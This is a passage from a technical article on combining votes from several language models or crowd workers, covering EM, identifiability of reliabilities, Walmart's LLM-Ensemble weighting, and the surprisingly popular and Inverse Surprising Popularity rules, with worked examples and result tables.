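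Hard decisions can stop the process too early. In the pool with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, agreement with the unweighted vote gives reliability estimates of 0.82, 0.76 and 0.76, and log-odds weights of 1.52, 1.15 and 1.15. The two weak models together still outvote the strong one, so the provisional answers don't change and hard EM stops with the unweighted vote's accuracy of 79.2%. CRH also stops there if it divides each model's error by the total error.

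Ordinary EM keeps the probabilities and continues. With an unlimited supply of questions, its first estimates are 0.72, 0.70 and 0.70, even closer together than those of hard EM. But they move apart a little in every round, and in the eleventh the strong model's answer becomes more probable than the answer the two weak models share. The estimates eventually reach 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and the vote is then right 90% of the time, which fits Dawid and Skene's description of EM as "slow but sure".

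### What the votes can reveal about reliability

EM could recover the reliabilities in that example because only one plausible set fits the votes. Statisticians call a model's parameters identifiable when the distribution of votes determines them. If the parameters aren't identifiable, adding more questions won't help EM recover them.

For two options, Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, measure reliability as θᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1, which is 0 for a source that guesses and 1 for one that is always right. If errors are independent and both options are equally likely to be true, the share of questions on which sources i and j agree, minus the share on which they disagree, is

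Cᵢⱼ = θᵢθⱼ

Two sources provide only this one product. If they agree 74% of the time, C is 0.48, which fits reliabilities of 90% and 80% (0.8 × 0.6) as well as it fits 98% and 75% (0.96 × 0.5). Asking the sources more questions would not show which pair is correct.

A third source adds two more products, and the three can be solved for each source:

θ₁² = C₁₂C₁₃ / C₂₃

Suppose the third source is right 70% of the time. It then agrees with the first on 66% of questions and with the second on 62%, so C₁₃ is 0.32 and C₂₃ is 0.24. This gives θ₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so the first source's reliability is 90%. If any of the three sources guesses at random, the formula divides by zero for at least one of them.

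A fourth source makes it possible to check the assumptions, because every group of three should give the same result. In the four-model example, the group of A, C and D gives a reliability of about 0.72 for A, while any group that contains both A and B gives 1. This gap could be chance with only five questions, but with thousands it would suggest that A and B aren't independent.

#### The mirror image with two options

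The formula gives θ₁², so it doesn't determine the sign of θ₁. Changing the sign of every θ leaves all the products unchanged. Sources with reliabilities of 90%, 80% and 70% therefore produce the same votes as sources with reliabilities of 10%, 20% and 30% if the true answer to every question is switched. In the four-model example, reliabilities of 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.6 fit exactly as well as 1, 1, 0.6 and 0.4.

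Ruling out one of the two solutions requires an extra assumption. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) lists three common choices, which are that every source, the average source, or one particular source is at least as good as chance. Bonald and Combes assume that the average source is better than chance. This is reasonable for most factual questions, but it could fail on a test made up of questions that models tend to get wrong.

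#### Three or more options

With three or more options, the one-coin model has no such mirror image. For example, on questions with three options, any two sources agree half the time if each is right two thirds of the time, and also if both are always wrong. Pairwise agreement therefore can't distinguish these cases, but agreement among three sources can. Three sources that are always wrong choose between only two options, so at least two of them always agree, and all three agree on 25% of questions. Three sources that are each right two thirds of the time all agree on 31% of questions and give three different answers on 11%.

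Rozza and colleagues turn this difference into a general result, their Proposition 1. For source i and two informative helpers g and h, it gives

pᵢ = 1/K + [(K − 1)/(K − 2)] × A₃/A₂

A₂ is the rate at which g and h agree, minus 1/K. A₃ is the rate at which all three sources agree, minus the sum of their three pairwise agreement rates divided by K, plus 2/K². In the example, A₂ is 1/6 for both groups, while A₃ is 1/36 for the better sources and −1/36 for those that are never right, so the formula gives reliabilities of 2/3 and 0. With two options, the formula can't be used because both K − 2 and A₃ are zero.

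The proposition requires at least three sources whose reliability differs from 1/K, but none of them has to be better than chance. It also assumes that the options are fixed in advance, that each source is equally reliable on every question, that errors are conditionally independent, and that wrong answers are spread evenly.

The last assumption is crucial. Suppose every question has three options, one of which is a tempting wrong answer. Each source independently picks the tempting answer two thirds of the time and each of the other two options one sixth of the time. The sources are then right only one sixth of the time, but their votes have the same distribution as those of sources that are right two thirds of the time. Even with unlimited data, the one-coin model would select the tempting answer as the true one. For factual questions about common misconceptions, this is a more realistic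 danger than a pool of models whose errors are random but more frequent than under random guessing.

A full confusion matrix allows for uneven errors, but it brings back the ambiguity for any number of options. Renaming the true categories and rearranging the rows of every matrix to match does not change the probability of any vote. With ten categories there are 10!, or about 3.6 million, such solutions, so one again has to assume, for example, that most sources are usually right. Apart from this renaming, the matrices can be identified under suitable conditions. Tensor methods do this using the combinations of answers from groups of three sources, while *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) shows how to use pairs.

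### How many questions it takes

Real agreement rates come from a limited number of questions, and dividing one uncertain number by another magnifies the error. For the sources with reliabilities of 90%, 80% and 70%, a rough calculation for 100 questions puts the standard error of the first source's estimated reliability at about 8 percentage points, compared with 3 points with an answer key. Reaching 3 points without an answer key takes about seven times as many questions.

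Bonald and Combes prove how the required number grows. To estimate every reliability within a margin ε, their method needs a number of questions that is, apart from a logarithmic factor, proportional to

1 / (α²a⁴ε²)

where α is the probability that a source answers a given question and a is a measure of how informative the best helpers are. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. So does halving α, because two sources must both answer a question before one can compare them. The helpers matter most: for two equally good ones, a is simply their θ, so replacing helpers with 90% reliability by helpers with 60% multiplies the number by 4⁴, or 256.

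Choosing between the mirror images is subject to a separate condition and gets harder as the sources' average accuracy approaches chance. Bonald and Combes also show that no method could do much better in the worst case. Tables with a few dozen questions are therefore risky, especially if the models are weak or often decline to answer.

### Local maxima and starting points

Even with enough data, EM may not find the best solution. It can stop at a local maximum, where small changes no longer raise the likelihood even though a higher maximum exists elsewhere. CRH provably converges for some measures of distance, but only to a stationary point, which also may not be the best solution.

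A convex, or bowl-shaped, objective would avoid this problem because every local minimum is also a global one. Shah and Zhou prove that no reasonable objective for estimating answers and abilities together is convex. In a simple case, one worker answers "yes" to one question. Let x be the estimated probability that "yes" is true and w the worker's ability. A lower value of the objective means a better fit. If w is 0, the worker is guessing, so the objective should have the same value c for every x. If w is slightly above 0, the objective should be below c when x is near 1 and above c when x is near 0.

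A straight line connects a point with x near 1 and a small positive w, where the objective is below c, to the point x = w = 0, where it equals c. A convex objective would have to stay below c everywhere between these points. But close to the second point, the line passes through places where x is near 0 and w is positive, and the objective should be above c there, which is a contradiction. The argument relies on the model allowing for workers who guess, and Shah and Zhou show that a convex objective is possible without such workers.

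The starting point therefore matters. If EM starts with every answer equally probable, all reliabilities are 1/K, all weights are zero and the estimates never change. Starting from the unweighted vote, as Li and Yu suggest, avoids this. If the starting probabilities are vote shares and every source answers every question, the average reliability after the first M-step is also at least 1/K, because the average on each question is the sum of the squared vote shares, which is never below 1/K. With two options, EM then usually reaches the solution in which most sources are better than chance, but it reaches the mirror image if the majority is wrong on most questions.

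Rozza and colleagues tested how EM's starting point affects its results with nine small language models. They split their questions into training and test halves in ten ways and ran EM on each training half from 25 starting points. With one answer per model, starting every reliability at 0.6 gave test accuracies between 71.3% and 74.5%. Starting from each model's agreement with the plurality led to the same solutions. Starting at 0.3 always led to a solution that gave the strongest models negative weights and was right on only 8% to 9% of questions. Of 200 random starts, 56 ended in this kind of bad solution.

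The bad solutions had the higher likelihood in all ten cases. A common remedy for local maxima is to run EM from many starting points and keep the most likely result, but here that would have lowered accuracy from over 70% to below 10%. This is consistent with Proposition 1, which assumes that votes follow the one-coin model with fixed options, whereas the nine models shared errors and the candidate answers were only those that some model had given. The problem largely disappeared when each model gave eight sampled answers and each sample counted as evidence. In that setting, 247 of 250 runs reached the same solution, and the other three had a much lower likelihood.

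Comparing the result with the unweighted plurality vote can reveal a failure without any labels. For pools of three models, Rozza and colleagues also tried counting the eight samples as a single piece of evidence, and 58 of the 84 pools collapsed. On one split, the collapsed fits agreed with the plurality on 17% of questions on average, while the others agreed on 67%. Flagging every fit with less than 40% agreement caught 54 of the 58 failures, with two false alarms. This check would also reject a correct result in the rare case where the plurality is wrong most of the time.

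### Clipping extreme reliabilities

EM can also estimate a reliability of exactly 0 or 1, as it did for A and B, which makes the weight infinite. CRH has the same problem when a source matches every provisional answer. A simple solution is to clip the estimates. Rozza and colleagues keep every reliability between 0.02 and 0.98, which keeps the weights between -3.89 and 3.89 when there are two options.

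Clipping keeps the arithmetic finite but hardly reduces the overconfidence. With A and B at 0.98, the probability of their answer to question 5 is still above 0.999, even though the evidence is only five questions and an even split. A prior distribution over the reliabilities reduces the overconfidence more, because a prior has the most influence when there is little data. One such prior adds one imaginary correct answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each model's record. A model that matched all five provisional answers would then have an estimated reliability of 6/7, or 0.86, and a weight of 1.79. After 500 matches out of 500, the estimate would be 0.998, and the prior would barely matter. A prior wouldn't help with a copied model, because a longer record of agreement would only make the copy look more reliable.

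## The LLM-Ensemble algorithm step by step

LLM-Ensemble is an iterative weighted vote of this kind. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) developed it at Walmart to fill in missing product attributes, such as the age group or gender a product is meant for. Given the title and description of a "Toddler Girl Short Sleeve Graphic T-Shirt", for example, the models should choose "child" for age and "female" for gender. Each attribute has a fixed list of labels, so nobody has to decide whether two differently worded replies mean the same thing.

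Walmart sells hundreds of millions of items, and Fang and colleagues expected different models to do best in different product categories. Testing every model in every category would have been slow and expensive, so they drew on crowdsourcing research and treated each language model as a worker of unknown reliability. *Cost-aware LLM-based Online Dataset Annotation* (2025) mentions an earlier weighted ensemble of language models, from 2023, for medical questions.

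### The algorithm

The algorithm runs separately for each attribute, so a model can have one weight for age and another for gender. But each weight applies to every product category, even though differences between categories were part of the reason for combining models.

1. Enter the models' labels in a table, with a 0 wherever a model gave no label.
2. Give every model a weight of 1.
3. For each product, add up the weights behind each label and choose the label with the largest total.
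4. For each model, calculate aᵢ, the share of its labels that match the chosen ones. Missing labels don't count.
5. Change the model's weight to Kaᵢ − 1, where K is the number of possible labels. (Fang and colleagues write L for K.)
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the results stop changing or the algorithm reaches a maximum number of rounds.

The first round is an unweighted vote. After that, a model that always agrees with the vote gets a weight of K − 1, and one that agrees 1/K of the time, as a random guesser would, gets a weight of 0. A model that agrees less often than that gets a negative weight, but never lower than −1.

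Here is a made-up example in which five models label six products as male (M), female (F) or unisex (U):

| Product | A | B | C | D | E | Unweighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F | F | M | F | F | F |
| 2 | M | M | M | M | U | M |
| 3 | U | U | U | F | U | U |
| 4 | F | F | U | F | 0 | F |
| 5 | M | M | M | M | M | M |
| 6 | U | U | F | F | M | U or F |

Product 6 is a tie, and the published pseudocode has no rule for breaking it. Suppose a random choice picks F. A, B and D then agree with the vote on five of the six products, C on four, and E on three of the five it labelled. With K = 3, the new weights are 1.5 for A, B and D, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for E. In the second round, U gets 3.0 on product 6 and F gets 2.5, so the label changes to U. The weights become 2.0 for A and B, 0.5 for C, 1.0 for D and 0.8 for E, and nothing changes after that.

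The algorithm corrected the unlucky tie-break because A and B had a better record on the other five products. In a shorter table, the weights based on the first guess could have kept it in place. Without products 1 and 4, for example, C would match the vote on all four remaining products, and F would still lead on product 6 by 3.25 to 2.5.

### Where the weights come from

LLM-Ensemble is the same algorithm as iterative weighted majority voting (IWMV), which Li and Yu designed for human crowds, except for the setting and the symbols. They derived the weights by minimizing an upper bound on the vote's error rate.

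Under the one-coin model, source i adds its weight wᵢ to the true answer with probability pᵢ, and to any particular wrong answer with probability (1 − pᵢ)/(K − 1). The true answer's expected lead over that wrong answer is therefore

G = the sum over i of wᵢ(Kpᵢ − 1)/(K − 1)

The vote fails only if chance wipes out this lead for at least one wrong answer. A single source can shift the lead by at most wᵢ in either direction. If errors are independent, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of bounded random numbers strays from its average, caps the probability of losing the lead at exp(−t²/2), where

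t = G / √(the sum of wᵢ²)

There are K − 1 wrong answers that could overtake the true one, so as long as t isn't negative,

error rate ≤ (K − 1) exp(−t²/2)

A larger t gives a lower bound. Multiplying every weight by the same number leaves t unchanged, so only the proportions between the weights matter. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the best ones:

the sum of wᵢ(Kpᵢ − 1) ≤ √(the sum of wᵢ²) × √(the sum of (Kpᵢ − 1)²)

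The two sides are equal when each wᵢ is proportional to Kpᵢ − 1, so these weights maximize t. IWMV uses them with the agreement rate aᵢ in place of the unknown pᵢ. Li and Yu also allow for sources that answer only a random share of the questions. The missing answers lower t but don't change the best weights.

The bound is loose. For the earlier two-option pool with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, it limits the error rate to 50% with the best weights and 62% with equal weights, while the actual error rates are 7.3% and 12.3%. The bound is lower for the better vote here, but that isn't always the case.

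### Linear and log-odds weights

When the reliabilities are known, the log-odds weights are optimal, and Kpᵢ − 1 is a straight-line approximation to them. Near pᵢ = 1/K,

log[(K − 1)pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)] ≈ [K/(K − 1)] × (Kpᵢ − 1)

The factor in front is the same for every source, so it doesn't affect the vote. It is 1.5 with three options, and the table includes it so that the two kinds of weight are on the same scale.

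| Reliability | Linear weight, 3p − 1 | Linear weight × 1.5 | Log-odds weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 60% | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| 80% | 1.40 | 2.10 | 2.08 |
| 90% | 1.70 | 2.55 | 2.89 |
| 95% | 1.85 | 2.78 | 3.64 |
| 99% | 1.97 | 2.96 | 5.29 |

The log-odds and linear weights agree closely up to about 80% reliability. Above that, the log-odds weight rises without limit, while the linear weight has a fixed maximum. A source that is right 99% of the time can outvote four sources that are right 60% of the time under log-odds weights, but only two under linear weights.

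This can lower accuracy. Suppose three independent sources have reliabilities of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.75 on two-option questions. Their linear weights are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, so the two weaker sources outvote the strong one when they agree. The result is the same as an unweighted vote, which is right 91.9% of the time. The log-odds weights are 2.94, 1.10 and 1.10, so the vote always follows the strong source and is right 95% of the time. Li and Yu's upper bound on the error rate is nevertheless lower for the linear weights (52%) than for the log-odds weights (53%).

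Li and Yu preferred linear weights because the reliabilities have to be estimated. A source that happens to match every provisional answer would get an infinite log-odds weight but a linear weight of only K − 1. In a simulation with 31 workers, three labels and thousands of items, IWMV, its log-odds version and EM were equally accurate, and IWMV was the fastest. In another simulation, one group of workers was right 90% of the time on half the items and 60% on the rest, while a second group was right 50% of the time on the first half and 70% on the rest. No single reliability describes such workers well, and IWMV made fewer errors than its log-odds version or EM.

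Li and Yu also tested IWMV on answers from real crowds, and there they did compare it with an unweighted vote. In one dataset, 177 workers rated the relevance of web pages on a five-point scale and matched the reference only 37% of the time on average. IWMV generally beat both EM and the unweighted vote by at least four percentage points. In another, 17 workers judged whether smiles in photographs were genuine. IWMV had the lowest error rate for most amounts of data. EM did worse than the unweighted vote, apparently because different workers were good at different photographs. Li and Yu left the log-odds version out of these comparisons because it was usually less accurate and slower.

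Linear weights also don't measure how certain an answer is, because their totals only rank the answers. Log-odds totals convert directly into probabilities if the one-coin model holds. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) reports that temperature scaling, which adjusts all confidence scores with a single number, fails to correct the scores of weighted votes.

### What "theoretically optimal" covers

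Fang and colleagues describe LLM-Ensemble as "theoretically optimal" and cite Li and Yu for the proof, but Li and Yu proved something narrower. If the reliabilities are known, linear weights minimise the main form of their upper bound on the error rate, and log-odds weights come close. Both results assume the one-coin model and independent errors, and the log-odds weights are the best possible only if all labels are equally common. Weights that minimise the upper bound also may not minimise the error rate itself, as the example with reliabilities of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.75 shows.

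LLM-Ensemble has to estimate the models' reliabilities from their agreement with its own results. Li and Yu acknowledge that IWMV can get stuck in a local optimum, as EM can, and that its error rate is hard to analyse. In the earlier pool with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the algorithm keeps returning the same answers as the unweighted vote, as hard EM does. The true linear weights would be 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, but the estimated ones are 0.64, 0.52 and 0.52, so the two weak models can still outvote the strong one.

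Li and Yu do have a guarantee for estimated weights, but only for two labels and a single round of reweighting. With N sources that all answer every question, it requires an average reliability of at least

½ + 1/N + √[(N − 1) log 2 / (2N²)]

The theorem requires an average accuracy of 64% for 31 sources, but 93.5% for five. Walmart's five models fell short, averaging 87% for age and 90% for gender. Even if all five were perfect, the theorem would guarantee only an error rate below about 74%. It was designed for large crowds and gives no useful guarantee for a handful of language models.

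### Results at Walmart

Fang and colleagues combined five models that were current in early 2024, which newer models have since far surpassed. They also tested logistic regression and Walmart's rule-based method.

| Method | Age | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 65.3% | 68.1% |
| Rule-based method | 71.0% | 75.9% |
| Llama2-13B | 75.3% | 79.8% |
| PaLM-2 | 87.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama2-70B | 88.7% | 91.0% |
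| GPT-3.5 | 91.1% | 93.3% |
| GPT-4 | 93.4% | 95.2% |
| LLM-Ensemble | 95.6% | 97.9% |

LLM-Ensemble made a third fewer errors on age than GPT-4, the best single model, and less than half as many on gender. Fang and colleagues report that each dataset has 20 million items. Even with a thousandth as many, sampling error would be only about 0.15 percentage points, so the lead over GPT-4 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

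The reference labels came from crowdsourcing, so the accuracies measure agreement with people's combined judgement. Some of the remaining errors could be mistakes in those labels.

Walmart then used the age and gender labels to filter its recommendations of similar items in more than 200 product categories. An online test gave these results:

| Measure | Increase | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Value of goods sold | 0.38% | 0.039 |
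| Click-through rate | 2.16% | 0.028 |
| Conversion rate | 0.26% | 0.043 |
| Add-to-cart rate | 1.42% | 0.036 |

Each p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but none would pass the 0.0125 threshold that a Bonferroni correction for four tests requires. The test also can't show whether weighting helped, because Fang and colleagues don't describe a control group that received labels from GPT-4 alone or from an unweighted vote. The gains could come from having a filter with reasonably good labels, whatever their source.

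### What the weights could have changed

Fang and colleagues also report no unweighted vote of the five models in the offline comparison, so their results show that combining the models beat GPT-4, but not how much of the gain came from the weights. They didn't publish the weights, but one can estimate them from the accuracies.

Gender has three labels: male, female and unisex. If the algorithm had estimated every model's accuracy perfectly, the weights would be 1.856 for GPT-4, 1.799 for GPT-3.5, 1.730 for Llama2-70B, 1.682 for PaLM-2 and 1.394 for Llama2-13B. The two largest weights sum to 3.66 and the three smallest to 4.81, so any three models outvote the other two. When all five models vote, the only split without a majority is 2-2-1, so the weights can only break ties.

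The weights that the algorithm learned depend on each model's agreement with the vote, not its accuracy. This can't change the conclusion if the algorithm converged on the same products and all five models labelled each of them. The final vote was right on 97.9% of products, so a model's agreement with it can be at most 2.1 percentage points below the model's accuracy. The three weakest models must therefore have had a combined weight of at least 4.6, and no two models can have had a combined weight of more than 4.

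The same holds for age if one calculates the weights from the accuracies, whatever the number of age groups. Missing labels would make ties more common, but with these weights a larger group of models would always outweigh a smaller one. Log-odds weights wouldn't change much either. For gender, the two strongest models would have a combined weight of 7.01 and the three weakest 7.90, and both kinds of weight would break every possible tie among five votes the same way.

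How much this matters depends on how often the models tie. An unweighted vote that breaks two-way ties at random gets half of them right if the true label is one of the two, so good weights can add at most half a percentage point for every 1% of products with a tie. LLM-Ensemble beat GPT-4 by 2.7 points on gender, and ties would have to occur on at least 2% of products for the weights to account for one of those points.

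If the five models made independent errors, spread evenly over the wrong labels, ties would occur on only about 0.6% of products. At least three models would be right on 99.2% of products, so an unweighted vote would do better than the 97.9% that Fang and colleagues report for the weighted one. Probably the models often make the same mistakes, some reference labels are wrong, or both. Either way, the independence assumption behind the optimality claim doesn't fit the results well. With dependent errors, ties could be more or less common than 0.6%, and we would need the original votes to find out.

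Weights can matter much more when the models differ widely in accuracy. The nine small models that Rozza and colleagues tested had accuracies from 24% to 75%. Assuming four options for every question, the three best models have a combined linear weight of 5.3, against 3.0 for the rest, so those three can outvote the other six. Rozza and colleagues used log-odds weights, estimated without labels, which raised the vote's accuracy from 63.0% unweighted to 72.3%, still below the best single model's 75.0%.

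### Later tests of similar weights

No published replication of LLM-Ensemble appears to exist. Walmart's data is internal, and later comparisons of voting methods tend to use other baselines. Ai and colleagues, for example, compared their methods with the unweighted vote, Dawid–Skene and surprising popularity, which favours answers more common than people expected.

Weighting by agreement is nevertheless common. Crowd-Kit, a library for combining crowdsourced labels, includes a method called Wawa. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) describes Wawa as adjusting annotators' weights according to their agreement with the current consensus. Other methods use log-odds weights, as *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) does for models whose accuracies are known.

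Tests of related weights have given mixed results. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) simulated six independent judges, and weights learned by EM beat an unweighted vote whenever the judges differed in quality. With real language models, *Distilling LLM Ensemble Annotations for Weakly Supervised Malware Classification Using QLoRA* (2026) found that weighting alone did about as well as an unweighted vote, though a test set of 200 samples could easily hide a difference of one or two points. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) measured 59.9% for a weighted vote and 62.4% for an unweighted one in a pool dominated by variants of one weak model.

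*Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) deliberately uses an unweighted vote among eleven language models to label texts. An unweighted vote needs no training data or settings, and the paper's reasons for choosing it include earlier annotation studies in which it beat Dawid–Skene and similar methods when 10 to 20 annotators were all fairly good. Walmart's pool was smaller, but its models were also fairly good, and there too the weights could do little to change the result.

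## Weights from how often pairs of models agree

LLM-Ensemble scores each model against the result of the vote, so a wrong result distorts the scores. Comparing the models with one another avoids this. If one model chose B on 200 questions and a second model also chose B on 150 of them, the second chose B 75% of the time when the first did. Calculating this percentage doesn't require knowing how often B was correct.

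Ai and colleagues call such frequencies second-order information, while a model's reliability is first-order information. The full table gives, for any two models i and j, the probability that i answers a when j answers b. Because they shuffle the options, the letters have no meaning of their own. If errors are also conditionally independent, the whole table follows from one number per pair, the agreement rate:

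Rᵢⱼ = pᵢpⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ)/(K − 1)

The first term is the probability that both models are right, and the second is the probability that both give the same wrong answer. Two models with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 agree on 58% of questions with two options and 55% of questions with four. A model that guesses agrees with every other model 1/K of the time.

### Surprisingly popular answers

Ai and colleagues started from a rule for human crowds. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, although the capital is Harrisburg. Each person also predicted how the others would answer. Those who said yes expected almost everyone to agree with them, while those who said no expected to be in the minority. "No" therefore got more votes than people had predicted, so the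 rule selects it as the "surprisingly popular" answer.

To explain why this works, Prelec and colleagues imagine that 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% if it were. People who know both figures, but not which one applies, will predict a share between the two. Philadelphia is not the capital, so the actual share is 60%, which is lower than predicted even though it is a majority. Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote, and on the state capitals alone it made 48% fewer.

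Ai and colleagues' version uses the frequency table, rather than predictions from the language models, to work out how many votes each answer should get, given how the other models voted. It then picks the answer whose vote count exceeds this number by the most. But the frequencies are averages over all questions, so they can't show that a model expects to be outvoted on a particular question, which was the information that pointed to Harrisburg.

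Without that information, the rule amounts to a weighted vote that favours disagreement. If rⱼ is model j's average agreement rate with the other models, the weights are

wⱼ = 1 − (Krⱼ − 1)/(K − 1)

The rule gives a weight of 1 to a model that agrees with the others no more often than a guesser would, and a weight of 0 to a model that always agrees with them. When errors are independent and no model is worse than chance, more reliable models agree with the others more often, so they get smaller weights. Ai and colleagues instead attribute the rule's poor results to language models having weaker systematic biases than human crowds, which leaves less for the rule to correct.

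### Inverse Surprising Popularity

Their own rule, Inverse Surprising Popularity (ISP), changes how the expected votes are calculated. In place of each model's actual answer, it uses the answers that the model did not give, and averages over them. This reverses the effect of agreement:

wⱼ = 1 + (Krⱼ − 1)/(K − 1)²

With two options, the weight is simply 2rⱼ, so a model counts in proportion to how often it agrees with the others.

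Ai and colleagues illustrate the rules with four models and two options. Two models are always right (reliability 1) and the other two guess (reliability 0.5). The two perfect models always agree with each other, and every other pair agrees half the time, so the average agreement rate is 2/3 for each perfect model and 1/2 for each guesser. ISP gives the perfect models weights of 4/3 and the guessers weights of 1. The surprisingly popular rule gives the perfect models weights of only 2/3.

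| The two guessing models | Probability | Unweighted vote | Surprisingly popular | ISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.25 | right | right | right |
| One right | 0.50 | right | right | right |
| Both wrong | 0.25 | tie | wrong | right |
| Accuracy | | 87.5% | 75% | 100% |

The rules differ only when both guessers are wrong and the vote is tied. ISP then picks the answer of the perfect models, while the surprisingly popular rule picks that of the guessers. With four models that each agree with the others at least as often as chance, ISP breaks ties but never overturns the winner of an unweighted vote.

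### A larger advantage without more correct answers

Ai and colleagues prove a general ordering of the three rules, but it concerns a quantity they call the advantage and not accuracy. The advantage of an answer is its total weight minus the average total of all K answers. For the true answer, the expected advantage is

the sum over j of wⱼ(pⱼ − 1/K)

If every model is at least as good as chance and errors are conditionally independent, ISP makes each weight at least 1, and the surprisingly popular rule makes each weight at most 1. ISP therefore has the largest expected advantage, followed by the unweighted vote and then the surprisingly popular rule. Ai and colleagues calculate ISP's lead over the unweighted vote as

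the sum over all i ≠ j of (Kpᵢ − 1)(Kpⱼ − 1)² / [(N − 1)K(K − 1)³]

The unweighted vote's lead over the surprisingly popular rule is K − 1 times as large. The ordering also holds when questions vary in difficulty, but these formulas for the leads don't.

A rule with a larger expected advantage isn't necessarily more likely to pick the true answer, although they assume it is. In the earlier two-option pool with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the expected advantage is 0.52 for the surprisingly popular rule, 0.60 for the unweighted vote and 0.68 for ISP. Yet any two of the three models outvote the third under all three rules, so the rules always give the same answer and are right 79.2% of the time. With two options, the rules agree in this way for almost any three models. Giving every model two votes instead of one would also double the expected advantage of the unweighted vote without changing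 any answers.

The order can even reverse if some models aren't independent. With two copies of a model that is 60% reliable and two independent models that are each 80% reliable, ISP again has the largest expected advantage, at 1.00, against 0.80 for the unweighted vote and 0.60 for the surprisingly popular rule. But the copies always agree, so ISP picks their answer in every tie and is right only 60% of the time. The unweighted vote is right 71.6% of the time and the surprisingly popular rule 83.2%.

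### ISP in the simulation

Ai and colleagues simulated four independent sources with reliabilities of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and accuracy followed the order of the expected advantages.

| Possible answers | Surprisingly popular | Unweighted vote | ISP | Optimal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79.9% | 85.1% | 90.5% | 91.4% |
| 4 | 90.5% | 92.6% | 94.5% | 94.9% |
| 6 | 92.7% | 94.2% | 95.8% | 96.1% |
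| 8 | 93.7% | 94.9% | 96.2% | 96.5% |
| 10 | 94.4% | 95.5% | 96.5% | 96.8% |

The optimal weights in the last column use the true reliabilities, while ISP uses only the observed agreement. With two options, ISP still achieves most of the possible gain, because it only has to choose the better side when the vote is tied. It differs from the optimal weights in only one kind of tie, where the best and worst sources disagree with the middle two. ISP gives the middle two a slightly larger total weight (2.49 against 2.44), but the best and worst sources are right in 59% of these cases.

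ISP's lead over the unweighted vote shrinks from 5.4 percentage points with two options to about one point with ten, partly because ties become rarer when wrong votes are spread over more options. ISP's weights also become more equal. With ten options they can't exceed 1.11, so in a larger pool of models they could hardly ever overturn a majority.

### Estimating reliability from the agreement table

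ISP's weights depend on agreement in a fixed way that isn't optimal. Ai and colleagues therefore also use two methods to estimate the models' reliabilities from the agreement table, and then apply the log-odds weights.

OW-L chooses the reliabilities that minimise the sum of the squared differences between the observed frequencies in the table and those the agreement formula predicts. In the pool with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the strong model agrees with each weak one on 58% of questions, and the weak ones agree with each other on 52%. With enough questions, OW-L recovers the reliabilities from these three frequencies. Its vote then follows the strong model and is right 90% of the time. Ai and colleagues rule out the mirror-image solution by assuming that every model is at least as good as chance.

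OW-I treats ISP's answers as provisionally correct and estimates each model's reliability as the share of questions on which it matches them. This is one round of the hard EM described earlier, starting from ISP instead of the unweighted vote. In the same pool, ISP gives the same answers as the unweighted vote, so OW-I stays at 79.2% accuracy, as hard EM did. Ai and colleagues state that OW-L and OW-I converge to the same optimal weights as the numbers of models and questions grow, but with only these three models, adding questions would not be enough for convergence.

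Rozza and colleagues call OW-L and OW-I the closest published counterparts of their own EM method. On a laptop, OW-L took about ten seconds to estimate the reliabilities of four models from more than 56,000 questions, and OW-I took about six.

### Tests on knowledge, preference and prediction

The simulation didn't include OW-L or OW-I, but Ai and colleagues tested both on three real datasets. They used a stronger and a weaker model from each of four families: GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, Qwen2.5 14B and 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B, and Phi-4 and Phi-4-mini. Current models are much more capable than all eight.

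MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions, is the only one of the three datasets that tests factual knowledge, and it does so only partly. The usual MMLU test has about 14,000 questions, but Ai and colleagues started from 115,700. That number matches the complete download, which consists mostly of auxiliary training questions from other datasets. Their sample question is about a passage on stress, so it tests reading comprehension.

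UltraFeedback contains pairs of chatbot replies, and the models had to choose the better one. Its reference labels come from GPT-4's scores, so "accuracy" means agreement with another language model's preferences. The third dataset comes from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends automated health messages to pregnant women and new mothers. The models had to predict whether a woman would listen to the next message for at least ten seconds. The reference label is whether she actually did, which no model could have determined in advance.

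These are the results for the four stronger models. OW-L and OW-I had identical accuracies.

| | UltraFeedback | MMLU | ARMMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 56,380 | 109,820 | 11,785 |
| Questions on which models disagreed | 52.1% | 31.3% | 46.5% |
| Surprisingly popular | 72.25% | 88.26% | 84.60% |
| Unweighted vote | 72.21% | 89.32% | 85.24% |
| ISP | 73.26% | 90.01% | 85.78% |
| Dawid–Skene | 73.08% | 90.10% | 85.49% |
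| OW-L and OW-I | 73.66% | 90.37% | 85.78% |
| Best single model | 73.14% | 91.02% | 85.32% |

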